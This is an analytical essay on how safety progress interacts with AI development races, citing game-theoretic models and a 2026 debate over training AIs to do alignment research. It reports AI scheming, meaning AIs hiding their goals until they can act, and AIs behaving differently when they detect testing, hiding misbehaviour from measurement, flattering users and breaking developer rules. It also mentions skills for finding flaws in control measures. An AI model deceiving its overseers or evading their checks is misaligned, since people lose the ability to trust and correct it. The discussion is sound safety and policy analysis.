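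Now a breakthrough halves *c*. If both companies stay at 25 points, the probability falls to 39 percent. But the first company can do better by moving to 39 points, which raises the probability to 47 percent. Its rival responds, and they settle at 50 points each. Their systems are then twice as powerful as before the breakthrough, the probability is back to 63 percent, and each company still has an even chance of winning.

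The cancellation is exact because this contest depends only on the ratio between the two performances, so the reward for getting ahead never shrinks. In other contests, developers might offset only part of the benefit. They might also offset more than the whole benefit, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions about the contest and the breakthrough.

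### Developers that are already at their limit

A company can't always gain more performance by accepting more risk. At some point extra performance becomes too expensive, whatever the company thinks of the danger. If both companies in the example have a limit of 100 points, repeated breakthroughs have the following effects.

| Hazard per point (*c*) | Performance of each company | Probability of catastrophe |
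|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 63% |
| 0.005 | 100 | 63% |
| 0.0025 | 100 | 39% |
| 0.00125 | 100 | 22% |

The first two breakthroughs do not improve safety, but the later ones deliver their full expected safety benefit. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious, since such companies are already moving as fast as they can. Cautious companies have room to speed up, so small safety improvements may encourage them to be more reckless.

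The model leaves out breakthroughs that raise the limit. Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation in that case, though probably less than when companies are far from the limit. Suppose the research that lowered *c* to 0.0025 in the fourth row also raised the limit from 100 to 150 points. Both companies would move to the new limit, and the probability would be 53 percent instead of 39 percent. The limit would have to double for the spillover to cancel the breakthrough's whole benefit.

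Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find a similar pattern among states. Two states compete for a strategic advantage while each learns more about a dangerous technology. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. When the states are not deploying the riskiest versions, making those versions safer reduces the total risk less than expected, or even increases it, because a state may switch to them. Once the technology is safe enough, any further safety improvement reduces the risk.

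Total risk falls after a smaller safety improvement when the competing states are bitter enemies than when they are on better terms. Bitter enemies are already willing to deploy the dangerous version, so the improvement changes their behaviour less. This doesn't make hostility desirable, because in the model it either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged.

### Systems that are safe enough for their makers

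Risk compensation can occur even when a company has no rivals. The company may hold back a powerful system because the system's failures would make it unprofitable, or because its managers don't want to die in a catastrophe. Neither reason fully reflects the harm to everyone else, including future generations, so the company will accept more risk than would be good for everyone.

Suppose the company accepts a risk of up to 10 percent, while the limit that would be good for everyone is 1 percent. Safety research that cuts the risk from 30 percent to 8 percent leads the company to release a system that is still too risky. Research that cuts the risk from 8 percent to 4 percent does only good, because the company would have released the system anyway. Research that cuts it from 30 percent to 0.5 percent also does only good. Partial safety is harmful only when it brings the risk below the company's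 limit but not below the limit that would be good for everyone.

The example compares release with no release, which is too simple if research continues. A company that waits for the risk to fall below 10 percent will probably release eventually. The extra research then changes the release date but may hardly change the risk at that date. How much harm the research does depends on what the world would have done with the time before a later release, such as passing a law with a stricter limit.

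The argument is stronger if the company misjudges the danger. Suppose a system has a 12 percent risk of catastrophe from faults that show up in testing, and another 10 percent risk from a fault that appears only once the system can tell it is in a test. The company sees only the 12 percent and holds back. Research then cuts the visible risk to 4 percent, and the company releases a system whose true risk is nearly 14 percent.

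This is much less likely if failures are gradual. Weaker systems would then show milder forms of the hidden fault, giving the company a chance to notice it. A system with nearly the right goals would also do less damage than one with goals that were far off, so every bit of research would reduce the harm. The argument also fails if alignment is easy, because research on current systems would then probably carry them past both limits. It is most worrying if alignment is very hard, the managers don't realise this, and the failure comes suddenly.

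The effect of safety research also depends on who would otherwise have done it. Companies have good commercial reasons to stop their chatbots from insulting customers, so outside help with that problem may mainly free their staff for capability research. No single company has much reason to pay for a general theory that its competitors could also use, so theoretical work adds more to the total amount of research, whether the effect is good or bad. If a theory supplied the last step needed to make a nearly safe system profitable, it might do so years before anyone else would have.

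### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about how safety progress affects a race. Their paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (its maximum). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, that neither firm can influence.

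There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, at a rate that is either constant or rises with the distance from the threshold. During a pause, the existing system remains dangerous until the threshold catches up with it.

Each unit of a firm's capability raises its profit by a proportion α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit by a smaller proportion β. In the racing strategy, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing strategy, firms that are level at the threshold move along it at speed *g*. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader chooses whether and when to wait.

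The results are easiest to derive when the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. With a discount rate *r*, and relative to current profit, pacing forever is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) and racing forever is worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)). Pacing is worth more if

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β),

which means that the danger avoided exceeds the growth in profit given up. A firm whose rival will race whatever happens has less reason to slow down. It loses the growth from its own capability, (1 − *g*)α, and the rival keeps taking its customers. Slowing down even briefly pays only if λ is greater than (1 − *g*)α.

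Between these two values, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone. Below the lower value, the firms can't sustain permanent pacing. Above the higher value, pacing is an equilibrium but constant racing is not. The table uses α = 2 and β = 1.

| Speed of safety progress (*g*) | Lower value | Higher value | Outcome if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
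| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

Faster safety progress favours pacing because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. It also makes racing less dangerous, because the threshold stays closer behind the firms. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect never outweighs the first under their assumptions about the hazard.

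Safety progress can't always end racing. In the table it eventually does, because danger jumps to its full level as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. If danger instead starts at zero and grows in proportion to the firm's distance past the threshold, a firm only slightly over it runs very little risk. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can then remain an equilibrium however close *g* comes to 1. With α = 2, β = 1 and *r* = 3, values they use in their figures, this happens whenever each unit of distance adds 4 or less to the hazard.

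When both equilibria exist, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example, the leader starts exactly at the threshold and its rival slightly behind. If the rival will always race, the leader gets 0.3396 by waiting for it to catch up and then racing, and 0.3448 by racing at once. The difference is only 1.5 percent, but that is enough to keep the race going. In the interior of this region, both firms would be better off pacing.

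*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange between the heads of two leading AI companies at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" to the question of whether he would call for a pause if all his competitors were certain to join it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

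Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can develop a model for *L* units of time before its rival finds out, it can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) by racing in secret. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain pacing only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh see this as a reason for firms to let outside evaluators such as METR track their internal progress.

Whether safety research makes powerful AI arrive sooner or later also depends on the equilibrium. Suppose both firms are at the threshold and powerful AI is 9 units of capability away. Racing firms reach it in 9 units of time. Pacing firms take 18 if *g* is 0.5 and 15 if *g* is 0.6. If the firms are already pacing, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore brings powerful AI forward by 3 units of time, and does so safely. If the increase leads racing firms to start pacing, it delays powerful AI by 6 units.

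### An extension with capability spillover

In Fudenberg and Koh's game, safety research never speeds up capability research. The calculations that follow extend their model and are not among their results. Suppose a safety programme raises the speed of the threshold from *g* to *g* + *a* and the firms' maximum speed from 1 to 1 + *b*.

Measuring time in units that are shorter by a factor of 1 + *b* turns this back into the original game. The maximum speed is 1 again, and the effective speed of safety progress is

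(*g* + *a*)/(1 + *b*).

The hazard and the discount rate are both rates per unit of time, so both are divided by 1 + *b*. The effects of capability on profit, α and β, do not change.

Effective safety speed improves only if *a*/*g* is greater than *b*, so the programme must speed up safety by a larger percentage than capability. This is another form of the break-even condition, and for firms racing from the threshold, it determines whether the safety threshold is higher when they reach a given level of capability. The firms' choice of strategy also depends on the other two changes. A lower hazard per unit of time favours racing, while a lower discount rate makes firms more patient and can favour pacing.

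With a constant hazard, the discount rate drops out, and pacing beats racing if

λ > (1 − *g* + *b* − *a*)(α − β).

The programme now makes pacing easier only if *a* is greater than *b*. This requirement is stricter than the break-even test because *g* is less than 1. With *g* = 0.5, a programme that speeds up safety research by 20 percent has an *a* of 0.1. It passes the break-even test if it speeds up capability by less than 20 percent, but it makes racing more attractive if that speed-up is more than 10 percent.

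The stricter test doesn't hold for every kind of danger. If the hazard is constant, a programme that speeds up safety by 20 percent and capability by 15 percent raises by 10 percent both of the values that separate racing from pacing. If the hazard grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold, greater patience offsets most of this increase, and with α = 2, β = 1 and *r* = 3, both values move by less than 3 percent.

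### Three laboratories and a common rule

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds three competing laboratories to the takeoff model. Each chooses what share of its compute to devote to capability research, and a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the stakes of all three. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. A laboratory that arrives a year before two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three arrive together.

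A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard enough. If one rule binds all three laboratories, the reduction must be at least 0.0025 to make up for waiting longer for future profits. A laboratory racing the others requires a reduction of 0.083, or 33 times as much. It bears only a third of the hazard that its speed creates, which adds 0.005 to the requirement, and delay lowers its odds of winning the prize, which adds another 0.075.

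| | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months are an assumption rather than a prediction, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on capability research, as in the original scenario. The model shows how strong the contest must be to explain such a fast race, and how much more slowly the same laboratories would move under a rule designed to maximise their joint profits.

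Making safety research more productive speeds up this race. If it produces 25 percent more knowledge and the laboratories don't react, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 percent. But in the model each laboratory reacts by raising its research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements in Gan's table, this reaction cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. By the model's formula for arrival dates, the faster race in the 25 percent case shortens the takeoff period by about five weeks, even though the safety research has no direct effect on capability.

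As safety research becomes more productive, competing laboratories can first slow down and then speed up. In the model, they put 95 percent of their compute into capability research, the maximum allowed, when safety research is a quarter less productive than in the baseline. That share falls to 50 percent at the baseline, then rises with productivity and reaches 95 percent again when productivity has doubled. Waiting helps little at either extreme, because unproductive safety research adds little protection and very productive safety research leaves little danger to remove.

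### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026 with the heads of the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The accord calls for monitoring, outside audits, an internal team at each company to check the controls, and an independent board committee at each to oversee the results. It is voluntary and sets no penalties, though according to its text "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

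The voluntary safety pact signed by Trump and AI CEOs doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also supports a rapid expansion of data centres and plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

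In Gan's model, an accord that uses audits to make laboratories do more safety research doesn't slow the race, because a month's head start is still worth as much to them as before. If the audits raise every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the laboratories stop using compute to serve customers and put the remaining 75 percent into capability research. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent.

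The fall to 54 percent is still a large benefit, so the result is not an argument against audits. The model also exaggerates the reaction, because it leaves customers' payments out of a laboratory's profits. A laboratory in the model therefore loses nothing by taking compute away from its customers, whereas a real company that stopped serving them would soon run out of money.

One laboratory's restraint doesn't achieve much either. If it alone adopts the research share set by the common rule, its two rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the one the common rule would achieve.

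In the model, only a common rule or the immediate publication of all capability findings slows the race to the coordinated pace. With immediate publication, no laboratory can get ahead, and each one's research moves all of them closer to danger, so each takes the whole hazard into account. This conflicts with the advice to keep risky results private. Publishing works only if it is complete, and any delay gives the discoverer a head start. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would see the published findings.

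### The number of laboratories and the money they have

More competitors make the race faster. In Gan's baseline, two laboratories put 11 percent of compute into capability research, the takeoff period lasts nearly 28 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four laboratories, the share of compute reaches its 95 percent limit, the takeoff period falls to under 15 months, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 81 percent. Going from two laboratories to three shortens the takeoff period by almost ten months. If this were right, a new safety-minded laboratory would affect the arrival date of powerful AI far more by intensifying the race than by adding 5 percent to the field's compute, which brings that date forward by about 13 days.

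These figures assume that the number of laboratories doesn't change the total hazard at a given research share, so each laboratory bears less of the hazard it creates as the number grows. If each new laboratory adds its own hazard instead, the research shares can fall as laboratories join, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, from one laboratory to five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model. Firms divide scarce resources between safety and speed, which improves their chance of being first. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect building artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by her university,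 UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the same critical number. More resources can make the result safer when there are few firms, because firms that expect to gain from success spend some of the money on safety, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. Investment attracted by a reputation for safety could therefore lower or raise the risk, depending on how many firms are competing.

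Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) assume in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that more powerful systems are harder to make safe. When safety and performance each rise with the square root of the compute used for them, cheaper compute makes AI safer only if a 1 percent rise in performance lowers the odds of a safe outcome by less than 1 percent. If a firm doubles the compute it uses for each, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19 percent when that reduction is 0.5 percent, and fall by 16 percent when it is 1.5 percent.

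The models differ on whether one cautious firm can slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a firm credibly commits to moving slowly, its competitors slow down too. In Gan's baseline, a small step toward caution by one laboratory has no effect on its rivals, and only a large one slows them. With a smaller prize, the rivals would respond to a small step by speeding up.

### Why the models disagree about safer technology

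In the safety-performance tradeoff model, a company gives up performance for safety, and a breakthrough makes it less dangerous to take that performance back. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a firm mainly gives up growth while it waits for the threshold to rise, and faster safety progress shortens the wait. The first model describes a one-time breakthrough, while the second describes a change in the rate of progress. In the game, a single breakthrough that left *g* unchanged would raise the threshold once, and firms that had been pacing would race until they reached it. They would turn the whole improvement into capability, as in the tradeoff model, but they would stop at a level with no risk, because the game assumes that such a level exists.

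The source of the danger matters just as much. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that danger comes only from developing a more powerful system, so a firm that stops can keep its profits without further risk. Both firms continue until the hazard of going further equals the proportional gain in profit. If that gain is 0.1 per step and the hazard rises by 0.01 with each step, they stop after 10 steps, with a 39 percent probability of disaster along the way. If safety research halves the hazard at every step, they stop after 20 steps and the probability rises to 63 percent. A monopolist would stop at the same points with these numbers, so competition doesn't explain the result.

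If the danger comes from systems already in use, as in the game with the threshold, a firm can't be safe while it keeps its most profitable system. The prospect of safety progress then gives it a reason to wait. Real developers face both kinds of danger, and which one is greater may change as AI becomes more powerful.

The models also differ in how firms can respond to one another. In Gan's model, laboratories choose a research share once and keep it for the whole takeoff period, so none can reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other continuously, which is why they can sustain pacing. Real laboratories are somewhere in between, because they can change their plans within weeks but learn about a rival's best model only when the rival announces it or somebody leaks it.

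## The dispute over training AIs to do alignment research

AI companies choose which skills to train their models in, as well as how fast to develop them. In 2026 several alignment researchers proposed training models in the skills needed for alignment research, so that AIs could do much of it before more dangerous systems arrive. Critics replied that the same skills would speed up capability research, and that the harm from dangerous systems arriving sooner could outweigh the benefit of the extra alignment research.

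### Questions whose answers nobody can check

Language models improve fastest at tasks that a computer can mark, such as programming and mathematics. Alignment research also involves questions that no experiment can settle today, such as what goals a very powerful AI ought to have, or whether a plan for overseeing one has missed something important. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) call the skill needed for such questions conceptual reasoning. People use it when evidence is scarce, answers are impractical to verify, and they have to rely on argument. Once AIs do this work as well as experts, their output might far exceed what people produce unaided. Cooper and colleagues therefore think a lot depends on how soon AIs reach that level relative to the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

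Their index combines three tests. The most heavily weighted compares a model's ratings of arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI risk with those of human researchers. Another checks whether the model contradicts itself, for example by giving "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The third has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions, including some in which someone can predict what the model will do. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, where 0 is random guessing and the practical ceiling is about 91. One researcher rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so the score partly measures agreement with that person's judgement. But where several experts rated the same argument, they agreed with one another much more than the models agreed with them.

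### Handing over while AIs are still weak

The fullest version of the proposal is Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny published in February 2026. They define deferring as letting AIs do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. If there is too little time for anything better, they want to defer to AIs barely capable enough for the job, because stronger AIs are harder to oversee and more likely to be schemers, which hide their own goals and behave well until they can act on them.

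AIs may become superb programmers long before they have good judgement. Developers would then have to build even stronger and more dangerous systems before they had one fit to take over safety research. Training judgement earlier would shorten that wait. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest training AIs on tasks that demand similar judgement but can be scored, such as forecasting, and running experiments to find out which kinds of practice carry over to research. To test a model, they suggest having it try to reproduce findings from unpublished research, including MIRI's, that it cannot have read.

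Redwood Research does not expect companies to do all of this by themselves. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make models follow instructions on short, easily checked tasks, but much weaker reasons to improve the models' judgement where feedback is poor. Greenblatt and Stastny accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable, but they are wary of making AIs more useful in general, because success would clearly speed up AI progress.

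Wei Dai, who had earlier argued for making AIs better at philosophy, argues in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* for making them better at strategy as well. An AI with good enough strategic judgement might realise that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, is too dangerous while alignment is unsolved. It could then help people arrange a pause. Dai prefers this to having AIs refuse such work on their own, because a company would see refusal as a fault and train it away. Strategy may also be easier to teach than philosophy because the target is clearer and the skill builds on ordinary planning.

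This version of the proposal aims to gain calendar time, so it would also help with work that AIs cannot speed up. But one commenter pointed out that plenty of people already understand the danger and lack only the power to coordinate the world. Dai also warns that the plan could backfire if the AIs are misaligned, since they would then be better at taking over.

### When AI assistance leaves the world better prepared

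An AI that is better at research sets off two feedback loops. It adds labour to safety work, including aligning the next model. It also adds labour to capability research, which produces an even better AI researcher sooner.

In the break-even formula, *T* years of ordinary progress bring the stock of safety knowledge to *S*₀ + *sT*. Suppose that AI assistance multiplies safety output by *m* and the speed of capability research by *c*. Only *T*/*c* years remain, and knowledge grows by *sm* in each of them, so the stock on arrival is

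*S*₀ + *sT* × (*m*/*c*).

Assistance therefore raises safety knowledge on arrival only if *m* is greater than *c*. The table uses *T* = 4 and the illustrative *s* = 0.5.

| Safety multiplier (*m*) | Capability multiplier (*c*) | Years left | Knowledge gained by arrival | Change in hazard on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.0 | none |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3.0 | −63% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | none |
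| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | +65% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | +172% |

The test is slightly different for a project to train particular skills, because companies already use AI for much of their research and *m* and *c* will exceed 1 whatever the project does. The project should be judged by which of them it raises by the larger percentage. In the fourth row, AI assistance as a whole makes things worse, but a project that raised *m* by 10 percent and *c* by 2 percent would still lower the hazard by about 11 percent. In the second row, where assistance already helps a lot, a project that raised both by 10 percent would add nothing to knowledge on arrival and would only bring powerful AI sooner.

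The project may also just bring forward a skill that AIs would have acquired anyway. Suppose the skill raises *m* from 2 to 3 and the project delivers it three months early. For those three months, researchers produce three units of work a month instead of two. The total gain is three units, or one month of work at the higher rate, so the project breaks even if it brings powerful AI one month closer.

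### What is known about the two multipliers

On capability, METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has about doubled, mostly because of help from AI, which suggests a *c* somewhat below 2 at that company. Nobody has published a comparable figure for safety research, and most forecasts of AI-assisted research treat safety and capability as a single activity.

According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, it is unclear whether AI raises the productivity of safety teams more or less than that of other teams. The paper recommends that companies test AIs separately on safety and capability research and survey both kinds of staff. Randomised trials comparing work done with and without AI would be better but more expensive. Another concern in the paper is that safety is harder to measure, and so harder to automate. This concern is strongest where AIs hide their misbehaviour, because an apparent improvement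 may mean that they have become better at hiding it.

Greenblatt and Stastny of Redwood Research give a reason to expect the opposite. They think that keeping AIs trustworthy enough to defer to benefits more from extra thinking, and less from extra computing power, than capability research does. If so, *m* should grow relative to *c* as AI labour becomes abundant and chips remain scarce. The argument applies best to theory and strategy, but current AIs are weakest in those areas.

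There are few reports of how much AIs speed up alignment research in practice. One researcher has guessed that AIs able to do week-long machine learning tasks, but without interesting ideas of their own, could speed up safety work five- to tenfold if they were cheap and fast enough. *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) describes a similar attempt by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact. Their system did not usefully speed up their own research, though it showed them some of the ways automated alignment research fails. One small team's experience is weak evidence about what a large company could build, but it is a reason not to assume that *m* is high because AIs write good code.

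The two multipliers may also depend on different AIs. Companies can use their strongest models for capability research before releasing them. Independent alignment researchers have to wait for the public versions, so their *m* could lag behind the companies' *c* even if AI is equally good at both kinds of work.

### Work that gets no faster

On LessWrong, a critic of the proposal argued that anything that speeds up AI leaves less time for every project that needs it, such as campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new alignment method and developing technology to verify how companies use their chips. The critic said that having the AIs of six months from now would be very useful to a laboratory but would not make it much easier for people working in Congress to pass bills.

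A commenter objected that the critic had left out the extra AI labour. The critic agreed that this labour could make up for much of the lost time, but not in the work the critic found most promising.

The more safety work there is that AI cannot speed up, the more it must speed up the rest. If a fraction *f* of safety work gets no faster and AI multiplies the rest by *n*, then *m* = *f* + (1 − *f*)*n*. For *m* to exceed *c* when *c* is 2, *n* must exceed 2.3 if a quarter of the work gets no faster, 3 if half does not, and 5 if three quarters does not. These figures assume that more of one kind of work can make up for less of the other. If each result also has to wait for a slow step, as in Soares's model of serial research, and the slow steps take up half the time, *m* cannot reach 2 however good the AI becomes.

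AI help with politics might not favour caution either. The critic expects the companies to be better placed to lobby for what they want, which would probably not be a pause, because they will have the best models and the most computing power. A researcher who builds datasets for conceptual reasoning replied that, instead of training AIs to lobby, people could train them to judge whether a pause is needed, which should help whichever side is right. That works only if the people making the decision ask the AI and believe it. One commenter on Dai's proposal feared that companies would train models to play down the risks of building stronger ones.

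### Whether philosophy makes a better AI engineer

The critic's other main argument is that the same weaknesses hold AIs back in both alignment and capability research. Present AIs have poor judgement about what to believe, struggle with messy concepts and are unreliable when nobody can tell them the right answer. Fixing any of these would presumably help an AI design a new network architecture as well as a new alignment method. The critic grants that skill at philosophy is less likely to help with capability research, but doubts that anyone can train it without improving messy reasoning in general.

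The critic's best example is the prompt "let's think step by step", a form of chain-of-thought prompting. The idea led to reasoning models, even though the prompt seems harmless because it only brings out ability that a model already has. Tillman (2026) thinks the long chains of thought in reasoning models have probably sped up general AI progress. So a simple technique for getting better answers out of a model can have very large effects.

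The example is weaker as evidence about philosophy. Researchers first tested the phrase mainly on arithmetic and logic puzzles, and companies later built on the idea with similarly checkable problems, so this was not a case of work on philosophical reasoning improving mathematics. The critic also mentions that training on logic problems has improved models at mathematics, but those two skills are unusually close. Both cases support caution about general techniques much more than about a collection of philosophical arguments.

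In the long reply, the defender reports that capability researchers often dismiss proposed philosophy datasets as too remote from the tasks their models do for customers. These researchers have found that training on one type of task usually doesn't generalize far, at least on a small scale. The defender admits they are not an expert on this and accepts some exceptions, including longer reasoning and training models to follow instructions.

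The defender gives the example of Ainu, a language with few living speakers. Somebody could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making it any better at ethics. This meets the critic's request for a narrow skill that can be improved alone, but language is an easy case because the model already has the underlying ability and only has to learn the language. Conceptual reasoning could be similar if models have the skill but fail to use it on certain subjects. If they lack the skill, the analogy fails. The defender saw something like the first case in older Claude models, which made absurd mistakes about numbers when reasoning about decision theory and, as far as the defender could remember, nowhere else.

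The defender also disputes that creativity is a case of overlap, though it seems at first to be a clear one. In programming, a company can generate a billion attempts, have a computer find the one clever solution, and reward it. The same procedure would mostly reward noise or whatever fools the grader in philosophy, because nobody can reliably pick out the one good idea there. So someone who wanted more creative AI engineers would train them on engineering.

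Some alignment questions are also about values and involve no prediction. A model could get better at reasoning about what alignment should aim for without getting better at predicting which training run will succeed. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* suggests that ethics may be even harder to evaluate than other conceptual research, and may depend on something particular to humans. The subjects with the least spillover into AI progress may therefore also be the hardest to teach to models.

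The results of Cooper and colleagues partly support both sides. At three companies, the model that led on many other benchmarks was not the company's best on the conceptual index, so the skills are at least partly distinct. But the leading models' scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, as those models became more capable in general. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* raises the possibility that training for mathematics and code damages philosophical ability. If it does, some of the models that are best at philosophy may be intermediate versions that companies train further before release, and using them would require no new training technique.

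Others treat the overlap as an advantage. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* starts from the view that AI "slop", meaning plausible but poor work, is the most likely route to disaster, and concludes that capability and alignment researchers both have reason to get rid of it. By the defender's reasoning, this is a poor project for outsiders, because companies already want reliable models and outsiders can add little that the companies wouldn't do anyway.

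### Can the work be both easy and harmless?

The critic finds three beliefs hard to reconcile: that outsiders can easily improve AIs' conceptual reasoning, that such reasoning overlaps with capability research, and that companies have already made all the easy improvements in capability. If a skill used in capability research is still easy to improve, then capability research still has easy gains left.

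The defender can keep all three claims by dividing the skill into two parts. The easy gains are in the part that companies neglect, such as reasoning about decision theory, and the overlap with capability research is in the part they already train as hard as they can. This is consistent, but it narrows the proposal. The AIs Redwood Research wants need good strategic judgement and the ability to anticipate what will go wrong, and both are more useful to a capability team than moral philosophy is. The skills that are easiest to separate from capability research may therefore not be the ones delaying a handover.

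The argument that companies would make the general improvements anyway resembles Christiano's defence of RLHF. Conjecture objected to that defence on the grounds that too few people were competing. This objection is weaker in 2026, when companies spend enormous sums on these skills, but it still has some force. Cameron D. (2026) argues in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe* that in complicated fields with many plausible approaches, outsiders should not assume that all their ideas have already occurred to the experts. Cameron D. adds that outsiders may find it easier to advance open-weight models, which anyone can download and which could also be dangerous.

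Suppose that powerful AI is two years away and that a project raises both *m* and *c* by 2 percent. If both effects last, they cancel. If companies would have found the capability improvement six months later anyway, the project brings powerful AI only about four days closer. If nobody else would have made the safety improvement, the project adds the equivalent of about 15 days of safety research. The capability effect is larger if companies would soon have made the safety improvement but not the capability improvement. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect the largest of their tests to start reaching its ceiling around August 2027, so others may soon make the safety improvement anyway.

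Both sides' arguments favour building datasets over inventing techniques. The defender suggests recording philosophers' discussions, writing test questions and doing the tedious work of adapting existing training methods to philosophy. Such recordings would be hard to use to improve a programming assistant. A new way to train models on questions without checkable answers would interest every company in the field, although the defender thinks the companies, or their AIs, would probably discover it too.

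The defender is more worried about spillover into skills that would help an AI take over but have little commercial use, such as finding flaws in the measures that keep it under control. The critic does not discuss this kind of spillover. Companies are not trying hard to train these skills, so outsiders could do real harm by improving them.

### Skill or trustworthiness

An AI that is brilliant at research is of limited use if nobody can trust its work. The critic points out that current models flatter users, are sometimes dishonest and depart from the rules their developers set. Research skill will probably improve as models become more capable, but trustworthiness may not. The critic would therefore rather work on problems such as models behaving differently when they notice they are being tested. The critic thinks this would help a handover at least as much as training AIs to do alignment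 research, with less risk of speeding up AI progress.

The defender replies that models are already aligned well enough for more skill to be useful. Claude Opus 5.5 is much more helpful with experimental alignment research than Opus 4.1 was, because of ordinary capability work. The defender expects such work to make models more helpful with conceptual research too, as long as they stay about as well aligned as they are now.

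The two sides are partly talking about different stages. An AI that is only fairly trustworthy can still contribute while people check its results. Suppose that human researchers produce one unit of safety work and AIs another three, and that people can use a fraction *q* of what the AIs produce. Then *m* = 1 + 3*q*, and with *c* = 2 the AIs help on balance if *q* is more than a third. A 10 percent increase in the AIs' output adds as much usable work as a 10 percent increase in *q*, so it makes sense to improve whichever is easier. The outcome is worse if people accept unsound results, which can leave them knowing less than before. A more skilled AI would also make such results more convincing.

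After a full handover, nobody is left to check the AIs' work. Redwood Research mostly treats scheming as a separate problem, but judges that on the default path, somewhat more of the risk comes from AIs that lack wisdom, competence or broader alignment than from schemers. For a careful developer with months to spare, it thinks most of the remaining risk probably comes from schemers. Training conceptual skill would therefore help most at the less careful companies, which are also the least likely to do it.

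A sharper objection is that the training could produce schemers. williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, argues that current AIs are already somewhat misaligned and are safe in large part because their conceptual reasoning is weak. A model that cannot think clearly about its own situation is less likely to work out that it has goals and that pretending to be aligned would serve them. Better reasoning would make AIs coherent, misaligned agents sooner, when their other abilities are weaker, so people would get less use out of AIs that are good at narrow tasks but poor at scheming.

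The supporters whom williawa criticises had called this "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines", but they expected the training to help safety more than scheming. Neither *m* nor *c* includes this danger, because it raises the hazard directly. If better reasoning raised the hazard by 20 percent at every level of safety knowledge, the project would have to add 0.18 units of knowledge to compensate, which is more than four months of ordinary safety research at the illustrative rate of 0.5 units a year. Conceptual skill seems to be rising even without special training, so AIs will probably lose this protective weakness anyway. Training the skill early shortens the time in which people can use capable AIs that still have the weakness.
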